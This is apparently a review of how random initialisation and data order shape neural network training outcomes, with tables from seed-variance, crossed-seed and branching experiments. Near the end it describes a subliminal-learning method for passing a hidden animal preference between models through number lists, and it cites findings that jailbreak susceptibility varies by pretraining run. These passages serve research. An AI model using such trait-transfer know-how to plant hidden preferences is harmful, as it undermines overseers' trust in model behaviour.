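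D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. Identically trained models should share a defect if the failure is structural, but have different defects if they are underspecified. To tell which is the case, the researchers retrain a model with new seeds, check that the copies score similarly on the standard test, and then give them "stress tests" that probe specific behaviour.

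They did this with 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on the ImageNet photographs. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, all started from the same pretrained network. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
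| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread widened on unfamiliar images, but by very different amounts. For ResNet-50, it grew more than twentyfold on pixelated images and only doubled on ObjectNet. The BiT figures mix two senses of path dependence, because the copies used three different distributions for their new starting weights, and the choice of distribution is a hyperparameter.

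A developer could not have avoided the weaker copies by choosing the one with the best standard test score, because that score was only weakly related to performance on the corrupted images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* argues that some of the small spread in standard test scores may not reflect real differences in quality, because a finite test set happens to suit some runs better than others.

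McCoy and colleagues used a single pretrained BERT and suspected that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. On most stress tests, the results differed systematically with the pretraining seed, so fine-tuning had not erased the difference. The models also varied in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. In one task, the correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

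### Repeated pretraining of language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of repeated pretraining runs. It uses Pythia, a family of open language models trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of English text. The study added 45 runs to the existing five, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Each run has 154 saved checkpoints over 143,000 training steps. The seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, except in a few extra 160M models where only one of them changed. The seed also changed how the software packed documents into training sequences, so the runs did not train on exactly the same sequences.

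Training was mostly consistent across seeds, with models of the same size improving on multiple-choice tests at similar times and reaching similar final accuracy. Individual answers varied more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. κ settled at about 0.5, which would mean that two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time on questions with four equally popular options.

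Two of the 50 runs, both at 410M, were outliers. Their loss rose suddenly during training and their final accuracy was unusually low. Statistics of the weights, such as average size and variance, began to look abnormal well before accuracy fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably, which is too late to count as the midway check described by property E on Hebbar and Hubinger's list.

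Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten seeds at each size to follow the differences during training. They compared the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, and the divergence is 0 if they are identical. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.53 bits.

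The models went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, they all gave nearly equal probability to every token, as untrained networks do.
- From step 16 to 256, they quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context, each in its own way.
- After step 2,000, they slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster.

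The smallest models hardly reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had started. Loss fell throughout, so models can diverge while all improving. Fehlauer and colleagues note that the learning rate was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected when those phases occurred.

By the end of training, the models agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended further apart than before training, though untrained models agree only in giving every token about the same probability. This is the pattern one would expect if training constrains a model least where it has the fewest examples.

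Some differences between seeds are only differences in timing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence. Each model that learned to do this learned it abruptly, at a step that varied with the seed. At 160M and 410M parameters, all ten models could do it by the end of training, while some of the smaller ones never learned. Comparing two seeds halfway through training could therefore show a large difference that later disappears. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation to initialisation, but the Pythia seeds also change the data order.

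### A continuous spread or separate clusters

An experimenter needs many more than ten runs to tell whether networks form distinct clusters, which is property C on Hebbar and Hubinger's list. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Every one-layer model failed. With three or more layers, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that could not.

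An average can hide such a split. If 70% of runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the average is 70%, the same as if every run scored 70%. But a developer who trains only one model has a 30% chance of scoring 0% in the first case and no chance of it in the second. The average can also rise either because more runs succeed or because the successful ones score higher. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of successful runs and their scores both changed gradually with model size, while the most common score jumped. This could explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models when researchers train only one model of each size.

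They found clusters in language tasks as well. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, and replaced the weights in each copy's last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They then trained each copy on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored close to 0% because it did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one group still scored about 0%, while another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all copies scored roughly 25% or more. A researcher who tested only the smallest or largest share would have concluded that the seed hardly matters.

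Accuracy can create a false split, since a tiny change in probability may turn a wrong answer into a right one. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the loss on the MMLU answers, which changes smoothly, and still found more than one cluster (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training mixture across runs had a single peak, so it did not reveal the split.

In another task, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler one based on word order, but other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other. New sentences then showed which rule each model had learned. In one mixture of data, three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so they were individually more consistent but differed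 more from one another. But with MMLU, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen did not show the split that the smaller version showed at the same 10% share. Greater size may therefore reduce the effect of the seed when the data favour one solution clearly enough, and make it more pronounced when two solutions remain possible.

### How much the seed matters

One reading of these experiments is that the seed hardly matters, since models of the same size usually reach similar loss and accuracy. Apart from occasional failed runs, such as the two Pythia outliers, this is a fair summary for a developer who cares about average performance on familiar inputs.

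The other reading is that the seed can determine how a model behaves where training does little to constrain it. The two readings are compatible because an average gives little weight to rare cases. If a behaviour affects one input in 10,000, reversing it changes overall accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models, differing only in their seeds, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities. The final losses all lay within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities, using questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new questions of these kinds, the median accuracy was 89%. On questions that mixed the two regions, best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across models.

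Only 15 models reached 30% on the mixed questions, and two of these were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss, about as many as random selection would give. Repeating the fine-tuning with other seeds usually changed the result much less than changing the pretraining seed did. Yang and Park also fine-tuned the Pythia models on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the 160M models and from 30% to 54% across the 410M models, though the two outlier runs may have widened the second range.

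Both readings also depend on how many runs a study has. If one run in ten belongs to a separate cluster, the chance of having no run from that cluster is 73% with three runs and 35% with ten. A researcher would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the cluster at least once.

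## Experiments that vary initialisation and data order separately

Most of the repeated runs described so far changed the starting weights and the data order together. To attribute a difference to one of them, an experimenter has to vary each while holding the other fixed. The two measurements overlap, so the results need careful interpretation.

### Effects and interactions

Suppose an experimenter trains a network for every combination of several initialisations and several data orders (a crossed design) and records a score for each. Every score then splits into four parts:

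score(i, j) = average + I(i) + O(j) + C(i, j)

I(i), the initialisation effect, is the difference between the mean score of initialisation i and the overall average. O(j), the order effect, is the same difference for order j. C(i, j), the interaction, is the remainder, which is specific to the combination of i and j.

Here are two possible sets of scores. In the first, only the initialisation matters:

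| First case | Order 1 | Order 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Initialisation 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Mean | 70 | 70 | 70 |

In the second, the same four scores appear in a different arrangement:

| Second case | Order 1 | Order 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation 1 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Initialisation 2 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Mean | 70 | 70 | 70 |

In the first case, the initialisation effects are +10 and −10, and the data-order and interaction effects are zero. In the second, every row and every column averages 70, so neither factor has an average effect and all the variation comes from their interaction.

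Suppose the experimenter can vary only one factor. With order 1 fixed, switching from initialisation 1 to initialisation 2 lowers the score by 20 points in both cases. With initialisation 1 fixed, switching the order changes nothing in the first case but lowers the score by 20 points in the second. So in the second case, a researcher who varied only the initialisation would attribute the whole spread to it, and one who varied only the order would attribute it all to the order.

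The general rule is easiest to state with variances (squared standard deviations). Let V_I, V_O and V_C be the variances of the three effects. Averaged over the settings of the factor that stays fixed,

variance when both factors vary = V_I + V_O + V_C

variance when only initialisation varies = V_I + V_C

variance when only order varies = V_O + V_C

Each single-factor experiment therefore measures the effect of the factor it varies plus the interaction. Adding the last two lines and subtracting the first gives V_C, so three measurements are enough to find all three parts. In the second case each measurement is 100, so the two single-factor variances add up to twice the total and V_C is 100.

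If small hardware irregularities make two runs of the same combination differ, this run noise affects all three measurements, and the estimate of V_C includes both the interaction and the noise. Separating the two requires repeating some of the combinations.

If training amplifies every small difference until the outcome is effectively random, each cell of the table will hold a number unrelated to the others. With enough rows and columns, the row and column means will then all be about equal, and nearly all the variance will be interaction. A large interaction is therefore not enough to show that certain starting weights suit certain data orders.

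Such a network is still path dependent in both senses. The definitions at the start involve changing one input to training while holding the others fixed, so they include the interaction. An average effect instead measures whether some initialisations or orders are better than others when averaged over the other input.

### BERT with crossed seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues used a crossed design to fine-tune BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights. All runs began from the same pretrained weights, except for a final layer of 2,048 weights that started at random. One seed set that layer's starting weights, and another set the order of the training examples. They trained all 625 combinations of 25 initialisations and 25 orders on each of three small tasks, and all 225 combinations of 15 initialisations and 15 orders on a larger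 fourth task.

The tasks were to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence implies another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST). The table gives the standard deviations of the scores, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | Training examples | All runs | Only order varies | Only initialisation varies |
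|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

Fixing either seed left nearly the whole spread in place. Dodge and colleagues correctly concluded that the two factors contribute comparably to the variance, but this is mostly because both measurements include the same interaction between them. For RTE, squaring the reported standard deviations gives 91% of the total variance when only the order varies and 94% when only the initialisation varies. These shares overlap by about 86%, which is interaction plus run noise, leaving about 9% for initialisation alone and 6% for order alone. The overlap is about 84% for MRPC, 68% for CoLA and 73% for SST. These figures probably understate the overlap slightly, because Dodge and colleagues averaged standard deviations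 and not variances. They trained each combination only once, so these runs can't show how much of the overlap is noise.

The small average effects that remain are partly real. Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seed of each type on each task and found a significant difference (p < 0.05) in all eight comparisons. But picking the extremes before testing them makes significance easy to reach. Even if 25 seeds had no effect, the best and worst would typically differ by about 2.8 standard errors, giving a p-value near 0.008. Three of the eight results are clearly stronger than that: initialisation on MRPC (p = 0.000002) and RTE (p = 0.0003), and order on SST (p = 0.00001). Initialisation 12 also came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST, which is further evidence of a real effect because the same seed produces the same final layer for each task.

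Dodge and colleagues suggest that data order matters more on SST because the dataset is larger. A larger dataset has more examples to arrange and gives the weights more training steps in which to move away from their initial values.

On the three small tasks, some runs failed, doing little better than always choosing the most common answer. Much of the spread therefore comes from the gap between failed and successful runs, as with the scores in the 60s and 80s in the tables above. Runs with the worst seeds failed more often than runs with the best, but no single seed determined whether a run failed. Because the initialisation covered only 0.0006% of the network's weights, the experiment doesn't measure how random starting weights affect a network trained from scratch.

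### One source of randomness at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier from scratch for 500 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They separated four sources of randomness: the starting weights, the shuffling of the data, the random alterations to the images, and cuDNN, a GPU library whose calculations vary slightly from run to run. For each source, they trained 100 networks in which only that source varied, and they trained another 100 in which all four varied.

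| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Alterations to images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Everything | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Varying any one source of randomness made the networks differ almost as much as varying all of them together. Averaging the predictions of two networks improved accuracy by about 1.8 points whichever source was varied, so the networks differed in useful ways and to the same extent. Their CKA scores were also similar across the sources. The result was similar for a small language model, where two networks disagreed on 17.3% of next-word predictions when only the starting weights differed and on 17.4% when every source was varied.

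Prediction disagreement splits in the same way as variance, because the chance that two runs give different answers to an input equals the summed variance of the possible answers. If changing the starting weights alone produces the full 10.7% disagreement, the other sources contribute nothing except in combination with the starting weights. The same reasoning applies to each of the other sources, so almost all the disagreement must come from the combination of all four, which is the second case above with four factors instead of two. This means that two of these networks that shared their starting weights were hardly more alike in their predictions than two that shared nothing.

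Summers and Dinneen explain this by the instability of training. They changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, around 10⁻¹⁰, and kept everything else identical. In their worked example, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The accuracy gap closed by the end of training, but the networks remained different. Over 100 such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of inputs. Any source that changes the weights at all will therefore produce at least this much variation, and in this network no source produced much more.

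The instability requires at least one hidden layer. In linear models, which have none, the same tiny change altered no test predictions, which fits the calculations for linear regression above. The amplification was also incomplete on MNIST, an easier task with handwritten digits, where nearly identical starting weights and the same data order kept networks closer together. These networks disagreed on 0.30% of inputs after the one-weight change, compared with 0.56% when everything varied and 0.54% when only the starting weights varied.

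When Summers and Dinneen trained the CIFAR-10 networks identically for the first 50 epochs and only then introduced one source of variation, the final accuracies spread nearly as widely as when that source was present from the start.

### How much of the spread is a difference in quality

Keller Jordan argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that, when training is long enough, differences in test accuracy between runs are mostly not evidence that some networks are better than others. Jordan trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each time. The test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and some pairs of runs differed by more than one point.

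Jordan split the test images into two halves to see whether the lucky runs were better networks. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. A developer who reran training many times and kept the best result would gain almost nothing on new images.

This happens because the networks' errors on different images are close to independent. Of the 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two successes were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. A network's result on each difficult image is therefore like the toss of a weighted coin, and a run can score slightly higher than usual by chance without being more capable.

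This allows an estimate of the real differences. Let e be the share of runs that get a given image wrong, and n the number of test images. Independent errors alone would produce an accuracy variance equal to the sum of e(1 − e) over all images, divided by n². Any variance beyond that reflects real differences in quality:

variance in true accuracy ≈ variance in test accuracy − variance expected from independent errors

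For the 64-epoch runs, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, which leaves a true spread of only 0.033 points. After 4 epochs of training, the observed standard deviation is 0.56 points and independent errors would produce only 0.22, so most of the variation is true spread, at about 0.52 points.

If Summers and Dinneen's networks also made nearly independent errors, the similar spreads in their accuracy column largely follow from the similar rates of disagreement. The spreads then add little evidence about which source of randomness makes a network better or worse, though the disagreement results still hold.

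Jordan repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment and confirmed that the variance comes from extreme sensitivity to initial conditions, not from any particular random factor, but the result depended on how long training lasted. If a run is too short for instability to wipe out the factors' separate effects, varying one factor alone should produce less than the full variance. By the arithmetic above, the shortfall would be the part that the fixed factors contribute on their own.

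This may help explain why several earlier experiments listed by Jordan contradicted one another. Fort and colleagues (2019) found that data order affected predictions less than initialisation did, but they used a learning rate below the best one. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the initialisation made networks agree more, while fixing the data order had no effect. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that data order mattered more. If most of the variance comes from the interaction between initialisation and data order, their average effects are both small, and changing the learning rate or the length of training could easily change which is larger. Fort and colleagues' result also fits the finding above that SGD at a deliberately low learning rate stays dependent on its starting weights.

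The differences in quality are real in two situations, one of which is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on MRPC 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated true spread was 0.21. For BERT-large, the model that Dodge and colleagues used, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the spread in their MRPC results probably reflects real differences in quality between networks.

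The other is unfamiliar data. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the true spread was 0.034 points on the standard test images but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same kinds of object. Jordan leaves the cause open. The result fits the repeated runs described earlier, where networks with matching test scores differed more on inputs unlike their training data. But neither Jordan nor Summers and Dinneen separated the effects of initialisation and order on such inputs.

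### The mislabelled Pythia models

The experiments so far used small classifiers or fine-tuning. For pretrained language models, *PolyPythias* provides a collection of repeated Pythia runs. Its main runs vary initialisation and data order together, but van der Wal and colleagues also released six extra models with 160 million parameters. According to their labels, three "data-seed" models differ from the original Pythia-160M only in data order, and three "weight-seed" models only in starting weights.

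The second label is wrong. Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that the weight-seed models had the same effective initialisation and data order as the original. The files saved at step 0 contain different random weights, but by step 1 the weights were identical to the original model's, apparently because something in the software reset them.

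Tang and colleagues then checked that training had continued from the copied weights. A language model stores a row of weights for each token it can read, and Pythia has some spare rows that correspond to no token. Training examples don't affect these rows, and weight decay shrinks them without changing their direction, so their direction still shows where training began. In the finished weight-seed models, the spare rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the same rows in the copied weights (cosine similarity above 0.999999997, where 1 means identical direction).

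The weight-seed models still ended up different from the original. The training used Adam, whose running averages of past gradients seem to have survived the reset, so the first gradient, which came from the discarded weights, influenced the early steps. Tang and colleagues calculated the update this would cause, and it closely matched the saved one. By the end of training, the weight-seed models were about as far from the original in weight space as the data-seed models were. The mislabelled models therefore amount to an accidental version of the one-weight experiment, in a language model trained for 143,000 steps.

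Comparing the data-seed models with the main runs, which vary both factors, does not isolate the effect of initialisation either. Tang and colleagues compared which rare tokens each model had not yet been trained on at early checkpoints, and found that the data orders do not match, although the documentation implied that each data-seed model shared its order with one of the main runs. The data-seed models do share the original's starting weights, so comparing them with the original still isolates the effect of data order.

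The error weakens any conclusion that relies on the weight-seed models to show how much initialisation matters. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) drew one such conclusion in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They scored each training example by how far its update moved the model towards its final weights. Across the Pythia models, literary text scored relatively high early in training, and scientific and technical text did so later. This pattern was highly consistent among the weight-seed models and somewhat less so among the data-seed models, so they concluded that data order may have a larger effect than initialisation.

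That comparison was actually between near-repeats of one run and runs with a different data order, so it gives no information about initialisation. The difference between orders is also hard to interpret, because Nishida and colleagues drew their examples from each run's own data stream, so runs with different orders were scored on different text at each stage. Their main finding about literary and technical text does not depend on the labels, and the same is true of the main results of van der Wal and colleagues, which come from runs that vary both factors.

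### Hidden preferences as a test of shared origin

To obtain the missing comparison, Tang and colleagues trained two new 160M models with different starting weights and the original data order. They also retrained the original model from its original seed to gauge the effects of newer hardware and software.

Their outcome measure was subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues had found that a model could pass on a preference for an animal through lists of numbers, but not to a model with a different initialisation. Their theoretical explanation was that if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs on any data also tends to move its weights towards the other's. Successful transfer could then serve as a test of whether two models have a common origin.

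In the test, the experimenter first fine-tunes a "teacher" to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The teacher then continues thousands of random number sequences, and a filter removes anything that is not a well-formed list of numbers. A "student" trains on 10,000 of these lists. Finally, the experimenter measures the probability that the student gives to the animal in new phrases of the same type, and compares it with the probability given by control students that trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

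Tang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| What the teacher's and student's base models share | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pretrained model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initialisation only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

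Chance alone would rarely produce a success rate above 2–4%, so some transfer took place in every row. Transfer therefore does not require a common initialisation, contrary to what the earlier results had suggested. But a common initialisation raised the success rate from 19% to 47%, while a common data order did not help. By this measure, the starting weights still had an effect after 143,000 training steps. The predictions of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, by contrast, showed almost no sign of shared starting weights. Ordinary predictions may be a less sensitive measure than transfer, though the networks and tasks also differ.

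Most of the gap between 47% and 97% seems to come from run noise, in the terms used above, rather than from an interaction between initialisation and data order. The retrained original had the same starting weights and data order as the released Pythia-160M, yet transfer between the two was only about as strong as between models that shared their initialisation alone. Beyond their starting weights, two copies of one pretrained model seem to share the effects of a particular run, including tiny numerical differences that training amplified. Research on refusals found a similar pattern. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that which harmful requests a 1-billion-parameter model refuses depends more on its pretraining run than on its data recipe, and that sharing only an initialisation or only a data order added no detectable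 agreement.

A third factor can easily enter such a comparison by accident. Tang and colleagues retrained the original a second time with a newer version of the same software, intending to keep the hyperparameters fixed. That model became much less receptive to hidden preferences than the others. They later discovered that the two versions lower the learning rate on different schedules. The learning rate reaches its minimum around step 115,000 and stays there in the older version, whereas it keeps falling until the last step in the newer one, so its total over the run is about 6% higher in the newer version.

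The method is a limited test of whether two models are related. The percentages pool many combinations of fine-tuning settings, so they don't give the success rate for any one combination. Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other, even between two models of the same size and design. A transfer may therefore fail because the student learns poorly from number lists, rather than because the models are unrelated.

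The advantage of a shared initialisation did not carry over to a second family of models, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo models. When teacher and student were built on the same model, 86% of runs succeeded. The success rate was 48% for models that shared only their training text, 37% for models that shared only their initialisation, and 37% for models that shared neither. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on number lists, even students built on the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage.

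## Experiments that branch or disturb a single run

Runs that differ from the first step show how far apart training can end, but not when they separated. To find this out, experimenters let two runs share part of their history:

1. Train a network to step t.
2. Make an exact copy of it.
3. Change one thing in one of the copies.
4. Finish training both.
5. Compare the finished networks.

Changing the data order at step t measures how much the outcome of training depends on the order of the remaining data. Slightly perturbing the weights instead measures how much it depends on the network's state at step t, which at t = 0 is the initialisation. Repeating the experiment for many values of t shows when the change stops affecting the outcome.

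### Loss barriers and swapped neurons

These experiments usually compare the finished networks by their loss barrier. Let A and B be the two sets of final weights and L the loss. The points on the straight line between them are αA + (1 − α)B, with α between 0 and 1, and

barrier = the largest value of L(αA + (1 − α)B) − αL(A) − (1 − α)L(B)

The last two terms subtract the loss expected from the two ends alone. In the one-weight model described earlier, the solutions 1 and −1 both have a loss of 0 and their midpoint has a loss of ½, so the barrier is ½. Researchers treat two networks as being in the same basin if the barrier is close to zero. Barriers also matter in practice because averaging the weights of two models gives the midpoint of this line. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives *Linear Mode Connectivity* results of this kind as one reason for merging fine-tuned language models by averaging.

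The test is informative only if the line is straight. Curved paths of low loss connect most pairs of trained networks, but according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), a straight path of low loss typically exists only if the networks shared their early training or their neurons have been aligned.

Alignment matters because a barrier can separate two networks that compute the same thing. For example, a network might have one input x and two neurons. One neuron multiplies x by 1 and the other multiplies it by −1, each replaces a negative result with 0, and the network outputs the sum. It therefore outputs 3 for both 3 and −3. A second network with the same neurons in the opposite order gives the same outputs. But halfway between the two networks' weights, each neuron multiplies x by the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the output is 0 for every input.

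To rule this out, an experimenter reorders the neurons of one network to match the other's as closely as possible, then measures the barrier again. If the barrier disappears, it was due only to the order of the neurons. If it remains, either the networks really differ or the matching algorithm missed the right order, since there are too many possible orders to try them all.

*BUMP* (2026) describes the progress of this approach. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that networks trained by SGD from different initialisations have no barrier between them once their neurons are suitably reordered. If so, random starting weights would affect how the neurons are numbered but not which basin the network reaches. The first demonstration, a family of algorithms called Git Re-Basin, needed a particular kind of normalisation layer and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Later work extended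 the result to other kinds of normalisation. In 2025, Theus and colleagues were the first to remove the barrier between transformers, the type of network used in language models, but they had to use a broader class of symmetries than reordering. A failure to align two transformers by reordering alone is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

### When a run commits to a basin

The branching design comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, in which Frankle and colleagues gave the two copies different data orders and random alterations to the images from step t on. They measured the barrier in error rate instead of loss, and called training stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the line.

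| Network | Task | Training becomes stable at | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | The start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies that branched after these points ended in the same basin, while those that branched earlier generally did not. This could have been because copies that branched later had less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test with equally long training after every branch and found the same pattern.

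Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, confirmed the result with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The first two or three epochs out of 200 determined the final basin. They also measured prediction disagreement, scaled so that 1 means two networks make unrelated errors. Copies in the same basin disagreed less than copies in different basins, but still disagreed somewhat. The later they branched, the less they disagreed.

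Changes in the kernel may explain this. The kernel measures how strongly a small training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In a linear model the kernel never changes, and there is only one basin. In Fort and colleagues' networks, it changed fastest in the early epochs, before the run's final basin was determined, and then changed slowly and steadily. Runs thus seem most sensitive while the network's features are still forming.

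### One nudge, with everything else identical

In those experiments the copies train on different batches at every step after the branch, so it is unclear whether they need continual differences to separate or only an initial one. To find out, Kwok and colleagues nudged one copy once, then trained both with the same batches, the same image augmentations and deterministic computation. They checked that the two copies finished exactly equal without the nudge.

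The main experiment trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. It used two kinds of nudge: one extra training step on a fresh batch, rescaled to a chosen size, and random noise in all directions. At the start of training, a nudge of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights reliably produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight was also enough, even though this change was smaller than the irregularities that ordinary hardware introduces.

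The same nudges had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, at step 125, about a third of the way through the first epoch. By the halfway point, only nudges of about 10% of the initial scale still produced a barrier. Early on, both kinds of nudge separated the runs, but later the extra training step did so more easily than random noise of the same size. The network's state therefore seems to matter more than the type of nudge at the start, but not afterwards.

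In the plots by Kwok and colleagues, the barriers reach about 4 for the standard recipe. Giving all ten classes equal probability results in a loss of about 2.3, so some networks on the line between two good classifiers had a higher loss than uniform guessing.

Reordering the neurons did not lower these barriers. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that a better algorithm might, and the ResNet-20 they used was much narrower than the networks on which Git Re-Basin first worked. But they note that the same algorithm usually lowers the barrier at least partly between networks with different initialisations, and they conclude that the nudge produced networks that compute different functions. Pairs with higher barriers also had less similar activations by CKA, which supports this conclusion.

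Kwok and colleagues call this sensitivity a butterfly effect, after the idea in chaos theory that a tiny disturbance can change the weather weeks later. The comparison is imperfect because a small gap grows exponentially in the textbook account of chaos, whereas neither the distance between the two networks' weights nor the barrier grew that way.

*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same design and also compared predictions. With VGG-16, a tiny nudge led to a substantial barrier only if applied before about step 2,500, and the barrier appeared only after that step. Prediction disagreement followed a similar pattern. For ResNet-20, the turning point came between steps 100 and 500.

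These times differ from those Frankle and colleagues found. ResNet-20 settled sooner, as expected if a single small perturbation disturbs training less than a new data order does. But VGG-16 settled later, at step 2,500 instead of 1,000, so differences in the training recipe or in the criterion for a barrier must also matter. The time at which a network settles therefore depends on more than its architecture.

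### Settings that change the sensitivity

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with other hyperparameters and another network design.

- Warm-up is the period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Lengthening it from 2% to 20% of training made the runs more stable.
- An 8-layer network with wider layers and a similar number of weights was the most stable of all, with barriers up to about 2. Kwok and colleagues suggest that it behaves more like a model that is linear in its weights.
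- Adam made training less stable than SGD, with barriers up to about 20.
- For batch size and weight decay, the paper contradicts itself. The main text reports that larger batches increased stability and weight decay reduced it, while an appendix reports the reverse for both.

The last disagreement is hard for outsiders to settle, partly because the runs differed in length, with 10,000 steps for the larger batch, 20,000 for weight decay and 25,000 for the standard recipe. The conference poster by Kwok and colleagues repeats the version in the main text. Even the wide network with a long warm-up had barriers after a small perturbation at the start, so no combination they tried removed the sensitivity.

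The result for Adam need not conflict with the earlier finding that Adam removes dependence on the starting weights better than SGD at a low learning rate. A network can lose every recognisable trace of its initialisation and still end somewhere else if that initialisation is changed slightly, just as the result of a dice throw depends on the hand's movement without resembling it.

### Pretrained models

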